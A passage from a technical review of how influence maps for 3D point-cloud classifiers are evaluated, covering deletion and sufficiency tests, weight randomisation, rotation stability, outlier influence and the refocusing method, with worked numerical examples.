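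MiSS reached a precision of 90.18% on PointNet and 87.01% on PointMLP, a more recent network that also processes points directly. Xing and Lagniez adapted four older rule-finding methods to point clouds, and the best of these reached 84.76% and 65.82%. On ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed shapes, they used 40 regions and kept at most five. MiSS was only slightly more precise there, with 97.19% and 94.98% compared with 96.07% and 94.78% for the best older methods.

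One would expect MiSS to win this comparison, because it selects its regions with the same test that then scores them. The high scores for every method on ShapeNet are a bigger concern, because they may mean the test is too easy to pass. Each replacement patch has the same number of points, size and centre as the region it replaces. The region's surface details disappear, but its position and rough extent remain, so an airplane with foreign patches for wings still has something where the wings were. If a network relies mainly on that rough layout, almost any small set of regions will seem sufficient.

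A simple control would replace all the regions and measure how often the label stays the same. The MiSS procedure skips this case and treats the empty set as insufficient without running the network. Without that measurement, a precision of 97% is hard to interpret.

Xing and Lagniez also assume that adding regions to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, and their proof that a set is the smallest possible depends on this. But Zheng and colleagues found that dropping harmful points can improve recognition, so adding them back can make it worse. When the assumption fails, the method can establish only that removing any single region would make the set insufficient.

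### The 600 least influential points

Redundancy complicates all these tests, and Levi and Gilboa (2023) show how extensive it can be in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*. They scored points by the number of channels in which each had the highest value, then trained and tested networks on only 600 points from each cloud, either the most influential or the least influential.

| Points kept | Clean shapes | With scattered outliers |
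|---|---|---|
| 600 most influential | 91.1% | 43.2% |
| 600 least influential | 91.0% | 90.3% |

On clean shapes, the choice between keeping the most and the least influential points made no practical difference. The results in the other column differ because outliers tend to supply the maximum value in many channels, so keeping the most influential points keeps the outliers, and the opposite rule filters them out.

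The 600 points at the bottom of the ranking work as well as the 600 at the top, but this doesn't show that the influence scores are meaningless, because the two sets are less different than they sound. In a cloud of 1,024 points, they share at least 176. Many points probably win no channel at all, and the ranking among those is arbitrary. If only 100 points win a channel, the "most influential" set consists of those 100 and 500 others with a score of zero.

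The experiment does show that the information needed to identify an object is repeated many times across its points. If no more than 424 points win a channel, the 600 least influential points include no winners, yet classification using them is still 91.0% accurate. This redundancy is useful for designing networks that tolerate outliers.

Levi and Gilboa trained new networks on the reduced clouds, so their test can't establish what an ordinary network relied on. A network that has received only low-ranked points learns to use them, but one trained on complete clouds may have depended heavily on the top-ranked points. Testing this would require giving that network the reduced clouds without retraining it. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this when they deleted 200 points from clouds on the basis of critical points and left PointNet's weights unchanged. Accuracy fell to 58.1%. The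 two results are compatible because a trained PointNet can lose much of its accuracy when certain points are removed, even if another network could have learned to do without them.

Colin and colleagues describe ROAR, a test for images that retrains the classifier after each round of deletion, so that a drop in accuracy can't come from unfamiliar inputs. On highly redundant data, though, a faithful map could still get the same result as a random one.

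### Randomising the weights

Another kind of check leaves the cloud intact and changes the network. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same afterward can't depend on what was learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018, along with a version that trains the network on shuffled labels.

Tan and Kotthaus object that the check "validates invalidity instead of feasibility", meaning that a map that fails is bad, but one that passes isn't necessarily good. They are right about the logic. Suppose a program calculates an arbitrary number for each point from the network's weights and displays the numbers as colours. Any change to the weights changes the picture completely, so this map passes, although it explains nothing. They also think the check tends to favour gradient-based methods.

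Whether a map passes a weight-randomisation test can depend on which layers are randomised. Critical points, channel counts and FBI scores use only the layers before pooling. Randomising only the classifying layers makes PointNet's labels worthless but leaves all three maps unchanged. Randomising the earlier layers would change the maps. Reporting a pass or fail is therefore incomplete without stating which layers were randomised.

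Even an untrained network can favour certain parts of an object. In a PointNet whose features come from a single layer with random weights, each channel is a linear function of the coordinates with negative values set to zero. The largest value of a linear function over a set of points always lies at an outer corner of the set, so the network's critical points would be at the tips of wings and the ends of legs. Deeper networks don't follow this rule strictly, but a map that highlights corners still needs a comparison with the map from a random network before anyone credits the result to training.

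The same comparison would help interpret Li and colleagues' finding that PointCloud Saliency Maps marked similar corners on four different networks. Those networks had all learned to classify the same shapes, so they might rely on the same parts. Similar maps from random networks would be much stronger evidence against the method, because random networks haven't learned anything.

Tan's 2025 dissertation adds a check in the opposite direction. Pruning a network, which means deleting a small share of its weights, often leaves its predictions almost unchanged. Tan argues that explanations should then stay stable too, since engineers routinely prune networks before using them. The experiments, run on image classifiers, remove 10% to 40% of the weights and compare the maps before and after by rank correlation, agreement in sign, and overlap among the top features. A stable map isn't necessarily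 faithful, though, since a map of each pixel's distance from the centre would stay the same under any amount of pruning.

Sensitivity consistency, another of Tan's proposals, avoids rewarding either change or stability alone. It disturbs many random selections of inputs or weights and records how much the prediction and the explanation each change. It then maps which parts the prediction is sensitive to and which parts the explanation is sensitive to, and the score is the correlation between the two maps. The distance map would score badly because it doesn't react to the weights. The test still can't rule out an influence map that changes in the right places but assigns the wrong scores.

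### No agreed standard

These difficulties also arise outside point clouds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, and reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. It also cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

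Their explanation is that every method depends on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which changes to the input count as small. A deletion test depends on the same sort of assumptions, so a method can score worse simply because its assumptions differ from those of the test. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report these assumptions along with the map, and supply a ten-item checklist for doing so. Such reporting would at least have made the two results for critical points easier to compare.

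*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until there is a way to establish the true answer. This seems too strict. If a map stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, we can tell it is unfaithful without knowing the true answer. Failing a well-designed test can be informative even if passing it proves little. The paper is more convincing when it says that explanation methods serve different goals and that no single measure can rank them all.

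### Do faithful maps help people?

Most people who look at an influence map want to understand the classifier well enough to predict what it will do. Colin and colleagues tested whether maps help with this, using images and 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images shown without maps. While studying, some participants saw influence maps from one of six methods. Others saw no maps, or maps of visually striking areas unrelated to the model.

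The researchers defined a method's usefulness as the participants' accuracy with its maps divided by their accuracy without any, combined over the three rounds. They used three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants without maps predicted its output correctly about 62% of the time, and those with maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, about 82%. Two other methods also helped significantly.
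- **Leaves from two plant families.** Three methods helped, though the effects were smaller. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for the huskies, but they were the joint best here.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** Half of the examples were cases the model got wrong, and the aim was to understand its failures. None of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with the standard deletion measure for images, which removes the most important pixels step by step and records how far the class score falls. The relation was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods included some of the methods that scored best on the deletion measure. Lower faithfulness also did not explain why the maps failed for the foxes.

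The comparison has only twelve data points, from six methods on the two successful tasks. The participants were also not experts, and an engineer who knows the network might get more out of a complicated map. A poor correlation with usefulness doesn't prove that the deletion measure fails to capture faithfulness, because an explanation can be completely faithful and still useless. Colin and colleagues give the example of handing someone all of a model's parameters. But the result undermines the common practice of using deletion scores to choose methods for human users.

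They suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output but not which features of those parts matter. Their data support this, since the maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. A map that highlights an animal's ear doesn't show whether the model uses the ear's length, its width or the shape of its tip. Fel (2024), one of the same researchers, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps are enough to spot biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel proposes training models to reason more like people, and extracting the visual concepts a model uses and then measuring the importance of each.

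## Rotation and the stability of influence maps

Deletion tests damage the cloud, which causes much of the trouble with them, but rotating an object preserves every point and all the distances between points. A stable influence map would turn with the object, so that a bright armrest stays bright. Levi and Gilboa drew FBI maps, which score a point by the size of its features, for one chair at several angles. On ordinary networks, the bright areas changed from one angle to the next. They changed less on LGR-Net, a network designed to give the same output at every angle.

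### A changed map can be correct

If the network relies on the backrest when the chair is upright and on the legs when it is tilted, the influence map should change. But if the network treats the chair the same way in both positions and the map still changes, the scoring method is at fault.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, make the same distinction for images. After an image is flipped, a classifier can give the same label but rely on an irrelevant region instead of the object, and a faithful map should show this change. If the classifier still uses the same evidence, the map should flip with the image. They also warn that two matching maps don't prove the classifier made both decisions the same way, because the maps may not reflect its decisions at all.

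Checking that the label is still "chair" doesn't settle the matter, since a network can reach one label from different evidence. An invariant model does settle it. Its output satisfies

$$f(Rx)=f(x)\quad\text{for every cloud } x \text{ and every rotation } R .$$

A rotation-invariant network gives the same output for any cloud and its rotated copy, even if the cloud is damaged. If we delete the backrest from an upright chair and from a tilted copy of it, the two damaged clouds differ only by a rotation, so the network gives them the same output. The same is true if we delete any other set of points from both, or move a point slightly in a direction that turns with the chair. The network therefore depends on each part of the chair in the same way at both angles. If a map of that dependence changes, the method that produced the map must have caused the change.

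### How a gradient turns with the object

In an invariant model, moving a point of the upright chair by a small step d has the same effect as moving the corresponding point of the turned chair by Rd. The gradient at point i therefore obeys

$$\nabla_i f(Rx)=R\,\nabla_i f(x),$$

a special case of a rule that Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove for any invertible linear transformation. The gradient behaves like an arrow glued to the surface, and turning an arrow doesn't change its length.

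A map needs one number per point, which can be the gradient's length or the sum of the absolute values of its three components. For the gradient (1, 0, 0), both are 1. After a 45° turn about the vertical axis, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71, 0). Its length is still 1, but the sum is now 1.41.

This can change which point ranks first:

| Point | Gradient | Length at both angles | Sum before the turn | Sum after the turn |
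|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

B has the larger sum before the turn and A has the larger sum after it, although the network behaves identically. The sum depends on how the arrow lies relative to the coordinate axes, which has nothing to do with the chair. The sum is always between 1 and 1.73 times the arrow's length, so two points can swap ranks only if the lengths of their arrows differ by less than a factor of 1.73.

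Integrated gradients, which multiply each coordinate's distance from a reference input by an average gradient, have a similar problem at the level of single coordinates. For a point at (2, 0, 0) with an average gradient of (1, 0, 0) and a reference at the origin, the coordinate scores are (2, 0, 0). After the 45° turn they are (1, 1, 0), whereas rotating the original scores as a vector would give (1.41, 1.41, 0).

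Crabbé and van der Schaar's guarantee for such methods covers only transformations that reorder the entries of the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a variant of the method and gives a quarter turn of an image as an example. That turn only moves pixels to other places on the grid, whereas a 45° turn in space mixes the x and y coordinates. For point clouds, adding each point's three coordinate scores avoids this problem. The total is 2 before and after the turn, because it depends only on the lengths of two arrows and the angle between them.

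The reference also has to turn with the object. A cloud collapsed to the origin meets this requirement, but the centre that Zheng and colleagues use in PointCloud Saliency Maps does not, because it is the median of each coordinate. For example, three points in a plane at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have their median centre at (0, 0), which is the corner point. After a 45° turn, the points are at (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the median centre is (0, 0.71), halfway between the other two. The corner point's score had to be zero before the turn, because the point was at the centre, but it can be high afterwards, even if the network is perfectly invariant. The shift is probably smaller for a cloud of 1,024 points, and using the mean instead of the median would avoid it.

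### Measuring stability

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose two measures for models whose output doesn't change under a set G of transformations. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, they are

$$\text{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,e(x)\big],\qquad \text{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big],$$

where s is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. A result of 1 is perfect. Invariance is the right demand for an explanation that should stay the same, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Equivariance is right for an explanation that should be transformed along with the input, like the gradient arrows. If a map has a single score for each point and only the object's angle changes, the two demands coincide, because each point should simply keep its score.

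Cosine similarity can be high even when the scores in such maps change order. The scores of A and B went from (1, 1.20) to (1.41, 0.85), which reversed their order, but the similarity is 0.94. A rank correlation would detect the reversal. Even two unrelated maps of 1,024 random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all the scores are positive.

Their experiment on ModelNet40 varied the order of the points, not their rotation. They trained a Deep Set, a network that ignores the order of its input much as PointNet does, and explained its decisions on 1,000 test clouds, randomly reordering each cloud's points 50 times. Integrated gradients and other methods that used an all-zero reference input gave each point practically the same score wherever it stood in the list. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation did not, because both draw their reference values at random.

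That is a good reason to avoid random references, but it doesn't predict how the methods behave when an object turns. Reordering is the kind of transformation the guarantees cover. The framework also assumes G is finite, and Crabbé and van der Schaar leave infinite sets, such as the set of all rotations in space, to future work.

Their results for nearly invariant models are more relevant to rotation. They trained image networks whose design favours, but doesn't enforce, the same output for rotated and reflected images. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant, but the equivariance of the gradients fell sharply. On images from a different source than the training set, integrated gradients had an equivariance of 0.87 and Gradient SHAP 0.81.

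A network can produce almost equal outputs at two angles and still have very different gradients there. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. A point-cloud network that has learned from rotated examples to be accurate at every angle may have the same problem. Its gradient maps would then be correct about the slope at each angle but of little use for explaining why the label stayed the same.

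### Averaging over rotations

Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a repair for explanations that should be invariant but aren't:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}e(gx).$$

Turning x beforehand by a rotation in G only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the average stays the same. With the eight turns of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, the repair gives A a score of 1.21 and B a score of 1.02 at each of those angles, and the ranking no longer flips. The repair is exact only for rotations in G, so if the object starts at 22.5°, which is outside the set, the scores change to 1.31 and 1.11.

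Averaging over all rotations in space would give each point a score of 1.5 times the length of its gradient. This would rank the points in the same order as gradient length, which can be computed from a single map. Averaging is more useful for methods without such a shortcut, but some of those are slow. In Levi and Gilboa's timings, LIME with 128 clusters took about 50 seconds per cloud, so averaging over 100 rotations would take about 83 minutes per cloud.

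The repair can mislead if the model isn't invariant. If a chair's map highlights the backrest in one orientation and the legs in another, their average highlights both parts weakly and describes neither decision. Crabbé and van der Schaar say that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model itself is invariant. *DAVE* (2026), a method for image transformers, has a similar risk. It keeps the parts of a map that move consistently under small transformations such as rotations, so it could remove signs that the network switched to other evidence when the image turned.

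### Shapley values at different angles

Shen and colleagues measured how much Shapley values, which average a region's effect over all contexts, change when an object turns. They divided each cloud into 32 regions, turned it by up to 45° about each of the three axes, and computed the values at each orientation. The rotation sensitivity of region i is

$$a_i=\frac{\max_R\phi_R(i)-\min_R\phi_R(i)}{Z},$$

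where φ_R(i) is the region's Shapley value after rotation R, and Z is the sum of all the regions' absolute values, averaged over the rotations. They then averaged over regions and clouds. By this definition, the average region has an absolute value of 1/32 of Z, or about 0.031, which helps to put the results in proportion.

| Network, on ModelNet10 | Rotation sensitivity | Multiple of the average region's value |
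|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 5.1 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 5.5 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 5.6 |
| GCNN (DGCNN without new neighbour searches) | 0.174 | 5.6 |
| GCNN after adversarial training | 0.034 | 1.1 |
| DGCNN, rotation-invariant version | 0.010 | 0.3 |
| PointNet++, rotation-invariant version | 0.002 | 0.1 |

In an ordinary network, a typical region's value varies over a range about five times as large as the average value. This ratio barely depends on how finely the cloud is divided. For PointNet, it is 4.7 with 16 regions and 5.5 with 64, even though sensitivity drops from 0.292 to 0.086.

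The invariant versions work as a control. Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs, so on an exactly invariant network they can't change when the object is rotated, as long as the regions and the centre rotate with it. The small remaining changes may come from estimating the values by sampling, or from imperfect invariance. Since the same method gives almost stable values on these networks, most of the change on the ordinary ones must come from the networks themselves, and the maps are largely correct to show it.

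Some of that change is unavoidable when a network loses confidence, because the Shapley values add up to the score of the whole cloud minus the score of the empty one. If tilting a chair lowers the log-odds of "chair" by 5 and leaves the score of the empty cloud unchanged, the regions' Shapley values must fall by a total of 5. They could all shrink in proportion, which would leave the regions' ranking intact. Shen and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a proportional drop from a map that highlights different parts at each angle. It also uses only the two most extreme orientations, so a region that is steady at all but one angle can appear as sensitive as one that varies constantly.

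### What training changes

Training GCNN on rotations and shifts chosen to cause errors (adversarial training) reduced its sensitivity by four fifths, but also lowered its accuracy on ModelNet10 from 95.1% to 91.0%. Ordinary training on randomly rotated objects achieved much of the same reduction in sensitivity. With rotations about random axes, PointNet's sensitivity fell from 0.155 to 0.057 and DGCNN's from 0.173 to 0.052. With rotations about the vertical axis alone, DGCNN's sensitivity fell only to 0.158, which makes sense because the test also tilts the object.

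Shen and colleagues interpret adversarial training as making the network rely less on an object's orientation and more on its structure. The adversarially trained GCNN responded more to changes in local shape. Its sensitivity to edges rose from 0.017 to 0.022 on ModelNet10 and doubled from 0.014 to 0.028 on a subset of ShapeNet.

Shen and colleagues also measured interactions, the extra score that two regions add together beyond their separate effects. In ordinary networks, pairs of regions interacted mainly when few other regions were present. Under rotations chosen to cause errors, the most rotation-sensitive regions had relatively more interactions when many others were present than the average region did. They suggest that the networks had overfitted to a few large-scale patterns in the training objects, and that rotation made these patterns abnormal. If so, this is another way that the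 evidence itself changes with the angle.

The correlation between a region's average absolute Shapley value and its rotation sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 for the five ordinary networks on ModelNet10 and was 0.49 after adversarial training. Shen and colleagues conclude that networks can't ignore points on edges and corners, even though they fail to extract stable features from them.

Part of this correlation is probably arithmetic. If one region has a value of 4 and another has a value of 1, and both rise and fall by 25%, their ranges are 2 and 0.5. The first region looks four times as sensitive, although both change by the same proportion. The same effect should appear with other transformations, and it does, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.59 for changes of scale. For PointNet, the correlation for rotation (0.65) was hardly higher than for shifts (0.64). PointNet++ supports the claim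 better, with 0.81 for rotation against 0.59 for scale and 0.42 for shifts. Dividing each region's range by its average value would test the claim more directly.

### FBI's deviation and accuracy

Levi and Gilboa took a different approach and compared the stability of FBI maps with accuracy on rotated objects. For each point they computed

$$\delta=\frac{|\text{FBI}_{\text{rotated}}-\text{FBI}_{\text{clean}}|}{\text{FBI}_{\text{clean}}}$$

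and averaged it over all points, shapes and severities of rotation.

| Network | Accuracy under rotation | Average deviation δ |
|---|---|---|
| LGR-Net | 91.1% | 1% |
| GDANet | 78.8% | 52% |
| DGCNN | 78.5% | 174% |
| RPC | 76.8% | 215% |
| PointNet | 59.1% | 2,873% |

The rotations were probably mild. The accuracies of PointNet and DGCNN match their averages for the rotation corruption in ModelNet-C, which rotates objects by up to 30° about each axis. Ren and colleagues chose small angles for that benchmark because objects in real applications are mostly seen from common viewpoints.

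The networks fall in the same order in both columns, and Levi and Gilboa conclude that a network with stable influence copes better with rotation. With five networks, a perfect match in that direction would occur by chance 1 time in 120, so the pattern deserves some weight. But it depends heavily on the networks at the two ends of the table. GDANet and DGCNN differ by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, although DGCNN's deviation is more than three times as large.

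Stability and accuracy could also be correlated without one causing the other. Jiao and colleagues trained image classifiers to select corresponding regions before and after a transformation. This training raised the stability of one transformer's maps from 0.14 to 0.27. For two other networks, on a larger dataset, it raised accuracy on transformed images by only 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points.

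A more serious problem is that δ measures how much the size of features changes, not whether the ranking of points changes. If every point's FBI score doubled, δ would be 100%, but the map would look the same once the colours were rescaled. If two neighbouring points with scores of 1.00 and 0.99 swapped scores, their order would flip, but δ would be only about 1%.

Very small clean scores can also dominate the average. If 99 of 100 points keep their scores and one rises from 0.001 to 1, the average deviation is 999%. PointNet's 2,873% could mean that its features change enormously everywhere, or that a small share of points had clean scores near zero. A median deviation or a rank correlation between the two maps would help distinguish these explanations.

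A change in FBI scores also doesn't show that the network's decision has changed. In PointNet without alignment networks, each location in space has a fixed FBI score, so a turned object picks up the scores of its new locations. If tilting the object increases a feature channel that the classifying layers give no weight, the FBI scores change but the decision stays the same. The table is therefore better evidence about how stable the networks' features are than about whether FBI maps explain their decisions.

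### Newer networks

The networks in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) update the comparison of networks, but not of influence maps. They tested ten networks on objects from five datasets and recorded how far the embedding, the vector that describes the whole object, drifts as the object rotates. They measured this drift as the loss of cosine similarity between rotations of 80° and 120°.

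For ModelNet40 objects rotated about the vertical axis, the drift was 0.259 for PointNet, 0.169 for DGCNN, 0.092 for Point Transformer and 0.024 for PointMLP. The drift was indistinguishable from zero for RIConv and RIConv++, which replace the coordinates with features that don't depend on the object's angle. In a separate sweep in 10° steps, a version of RIConv++ with extra training for robustness stayed between 90.7% and 94.7% accuracy at every angle. PointMLP, after training on a wide range of rotations, averaged 3.7 percentage points lower.

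A stable embedding doesn't guarantee a stable influence map. PointMLP is only approximately invariant, and Crabbé and van der Schaar's image experiments suggest that approximate invariance may not keep gradients stable. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves caution that accuracy can fall by 20 points even when the drift curve is flat.

A score computed from a network's internal features may change when the object rotates, even if the network's output is exactly invariant. Two of the ten networks use Vector Neurons, whose features are three-dimensional arrows that turn with the object. Summing the absolute components of these arrows, as FBI would, brings back the problem with A and B. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that other kinds of explanation computed from internal features were likewise reliably invariant only when the features came from an invariant layer.

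Nobody appears to have published a rotation test of influence maps on PointMLP, Point Transformer or the RIConv family. RIConv++ would suit such a test well because it is rotation-invariant, so any substantial change in its maps could be attributed to the scoring method. Chowdhury and colleagues have released their trained networks, so the test would require no new training. However, its results might not extend to other disturbances. When Chowdhury and colleagues added noise to the coordinates of ModelNet40 objects, the embedding of RIConv++ drifted by 0.537, compared with 0.143 for PointNet and 0.105 for DGCNN.

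## Corrupted input and influence that moves to outliers

Rotation adds no points to an object, but scanners also return outliers, stray points that lie on no surface of the object. Levi and Gilboa examined how outliers affect FBI maps, which score each point by the total size of its features. They trained DGCNN, GDANet and RPC on clean ModelNet40 shapes and tested them on the ModelNet-C corruption that scatters 10 to 50 random points in the unit sphere. On all three networks, the outliers had larger features than the object's own points, so the maps gave them high influence scores.

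Levi and Gilboa found this surprising, because earlier work on images had reported that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features than familiar ones. The two results don't really conflict, because the image work compared whole pictures of known and unknown things, while Levi and Gilboa compared points within a single cloud. A chair with 30 stray points is still a mostly familiar input.

Large features may reflect a point's distance from its neighbours or from the centre. DGCNN computes a point's features using the differences between it and its neighbours, which are small on a densely sampled surface and large in empty space. Outliers also tend to lie far from the centre, since half the volume of a unit sphere is more than 0.79 from it.

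### The outliers' share of influence

To measure the effect, Levi and Gilboa computed the fraction of a cloud's total FBI that belongs to its outliers:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{j\in O}\mathrm{FBI}(j)}{\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{FBI}(j)},$$

where O is the set of outliers and S is the set of all points. They averaged R over all the clouds and severities. If outliers had features of ordinary size, R would be about 2.8%, because 10 to 50 extra points make up only 1% to 5% of the cloud. An R of 6% would therefore already mean that a typical outlier has about twice the features of a typical object point.

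Levi and Gilboa plotted R against accuracy and reported a linear relation, with accuracy falling as the outliers' share rises. They found the same trend on real scanned chairs from ScanObjectNN.

| Network | Accuracy with scattered outliers | Accuracy on scanned chairs |
|---|---|---|
| GDANet | 74.31% | 43.59% |
| RPC | 72.55% | 41.03% |
| DGCNN | 70.50% | 38.46% |

Three networks are too few to establish a linear relation. They would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and their accuracies with outliers differ by less than four percentage points. Ren and colleagues tested networks on the same corruption and found a much wider range of accuracies, from 12.1% for PointNet to 91.7% for a DGCNN trained with RSMix, which combines parts of two objects in one training cloud. Comparing R for DGCNN trained with and without RSMix would be especially informative, because only the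 training differs.

The chair results are weaker evidence still. The three accuracies match 17, 16 and 15 correct out of 39. If the test used 39 chairs, each network beat the next by one chair, and if it used 78, by two. With 39 chairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 8 percentage points, three times the gap between one network and the next. ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN share other classes, such as desks and sofas, and testing on those could have shown whether the order holds beyond chairs.

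### Focus

R can only be computed if someone already knows which points are outliers. In their 2023 paper, Levi and Gilboa had proposed a measure without this requirement. It starts from any influence map with no negative scores, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. If p_i is the share of point i in a cloud of N points, the focus of the network on that cloud is

$$f=1-\frac{H(p)}{\ln N},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i .$$

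H is the entropy of the shares. Its maximum is ln N, reached when all N points have the same share. Focus is therefore 0 for an even map and 1 when a single point has all the influence. For four points with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the focus is 1 − 0.94/1.39, or about 0.32.

Levi and Gilboa measured a point's influence by the number of max-pooling channels in which it has the highest value. They call a cloud over-focused if its focus is well above the training-set average, measured in standard deviations, and under-focused if it is well below. Outliers mostly caused over-focus, and missing parts mostly caused under-focus. Accuracy dropped for both kinds of cloud, but a corruption can shift focus and cause errors independently, so the drop doesn't establish that unusual focus causes the errors.

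Made-up numbers can reproduce the effect of outliers on focus. Suppose 50 points in a cloud of 1,024 share all the channels equally. The focus is 1 − ln 50/ln 1,024 = 0.44. If ten outliers then account for 90% of the channels and the same 50 points share the rest, the focus rises to 0.60.

Under-focus can be an artefact of the formula. In PointNet without alignment networks, deleting 768 of the points that win no channel leaves the global feature and the decision unchanged. Yet the focus falls from 0.44 to 0.29, because ln N drops to ln 256. Levi and Gilboa divide by ln N to make clouds of different sizes comparable, but this works fully only when the focus is 0 or 1. Some of the under-focus they observed in clouds with missing parts may therefore come from the smaller number of points rather than a change in what the network uses.

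### Refocusing

Their remedy for corrupted clouds, called refocusing, removes the points that the network's own map rates highest:

1. Run the network on the cloud and count the channels each point wins.
2. Compute the focus f from these counts.
3. Keep the (1 − f)N points with the lowest counts, rounding down.
4. Run the same network on the points that remain and use its answer.

In the example with 50 equal winners, this filtering keeps 577 of the 1,024 points and discards every winner. With the ten outliers added, it keeps 415 of 1,034, so it removes more points when the map is more concentrated. An ordinary network isn't trained on such reduced clouds, so Levi and Gilboa trained theirs on clean clouds cut down to a random number of low-influence points, from 256 to 1,024.

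They measured robustness by mean corruption error, the standard score for ModelNet-C. For each of the seven corruptions, it divides a network's total error over the five severities by that of an ordinary DGCNN, then averages the ratios. DGCNN scores 1.000 by definition, and lower is better. Refocusing reduced DGCNN's score to 0.688, while its accuracy on clean shapes fell from 92.6% to 91.6%. It also reduced RPC's score from 0.863 to 0.728 and GDANet's from 0.892 to 0.718. An attack that shifts points along the surface to cause errors succeeded against DGCNN 99.3% of the time without refocusing and 37.5% with it.

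DGCNN's accuracy under each corruption gives a more detailed picture:

| Corruption | Ordinary DGCNN | With refocusing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Jitter | 68.4% | 86.8% |
| Random points deleted | 75.2% | 89.1% |
| Clusters deleted | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Scattered outliers | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Clusters added near the surface | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| Rotation | 78.5% | 77.9% |

The gain is largest for scattered outliers, where accuracy is almost as high as on clean shapes. But the two corruptions that add points account for only 48% of the drop in mean corruption error. Accuracy also rose by 14 percentage points on clouds with random points deleted, which contain no outliers to remove. That improvement more likely comes from training on clouds of many different sizes.

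More recent work has applied the idea to transformers already trained on large collections of 3D data. Li, Ma and Yin (2026), in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, combined point selection with two small trainable modules and left the main network unchanged. For Point-MAE, one of the transformers, the corruption error for scattered outliers fell from 1.075 to 0.298. On a corrupted version of ScanObjectNN, mean corruption error fell by 0.092 and 0.099 for two networks compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but rose by 0.039 and 0.119 for two others, including Point-MAE.

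Their formula reverses the original by keeping a share f of the points instead of 1 − f, so a more concentrated map leads to lighter filtering. They reason that when a few points dominate, keeping more of the others avoids relying on a very small subset. On one network, ULIP-2, point selection alone reduced mean corruption error on ModelNet-C from 0.863 to 0.656. If opposite rules both improve robustness, the improvement is poor evidence that focus indicates how many points are corrupted.

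### Does the network rely on the outliers?

Results from the corruption benchmark are enough to answer part of this question without an influence map. Removing the outliers from a corrupted cloud gives back the clean cloud, so comparing the two is a deletion test. DGCNN's accuracy is 92.6% on clean clouds and 70.5% on clouds with outliers, averaged over the severities. On average, then, at least 22% of the clouds lost their correct label because of the outliers. DGCNN labeled most of the other clouds correctly despite the outliers.

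R can explain individual decisions only if it distinguishes these two groups, and the toy cup from earlier shows why it might not. In that example, the score for "cup" is twice the first channel plus the second, and the score for "bowl" is three times the second minus the first. The table shows the results of adding one of three possible outliers to the cup.

| Outlier's channel values | FBI | R | Channels won | "Cup" | "Bowl" |
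|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | – | – | – | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.85, 0.65 | 1.50 | 31% | 0 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.10, 1.40 | 1.50 | 31% | 1 | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| 0.10, 0.75 | 0.85 | 21% | 1 | 2.55 | 1.35 |

An R of 31% occurs both in a case with no effect at all and in a case where the label changes. The channel count identifies the harmless outlier with values 0.85 and 0.65, but it gives the other two outliers the same score even though only one of them changes the label from cup to bowl. High outlier influence, by either measure, shows that the outliers could affect the decision, but whether they did depends on the classifying layers and on how close the competing classes were.

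On a real network, one could compare R on the clouds that changed label with R on those that did not, without any new training. Levi and Gilboa instead averaged R over the whole test set and compared networks, so their results can't show whether R predicts individual errors.

Refocusing offers more indirect evidence. Accuracy could hardly have risen from 70.5% to 90.2% if the filter had left most of the outliers in place, so the channel count must rank them high. The earlier experiment with 600 points supports this, since keeping the most influential points was disastrous only for clouds with outliers. However, both experiments used retrained networks, so they don't establish what the original network relied on. The filter also counts channels, whereas R uses FBI, and in the table the two measures give different results for the outlier with values 0.85 and 0.65.

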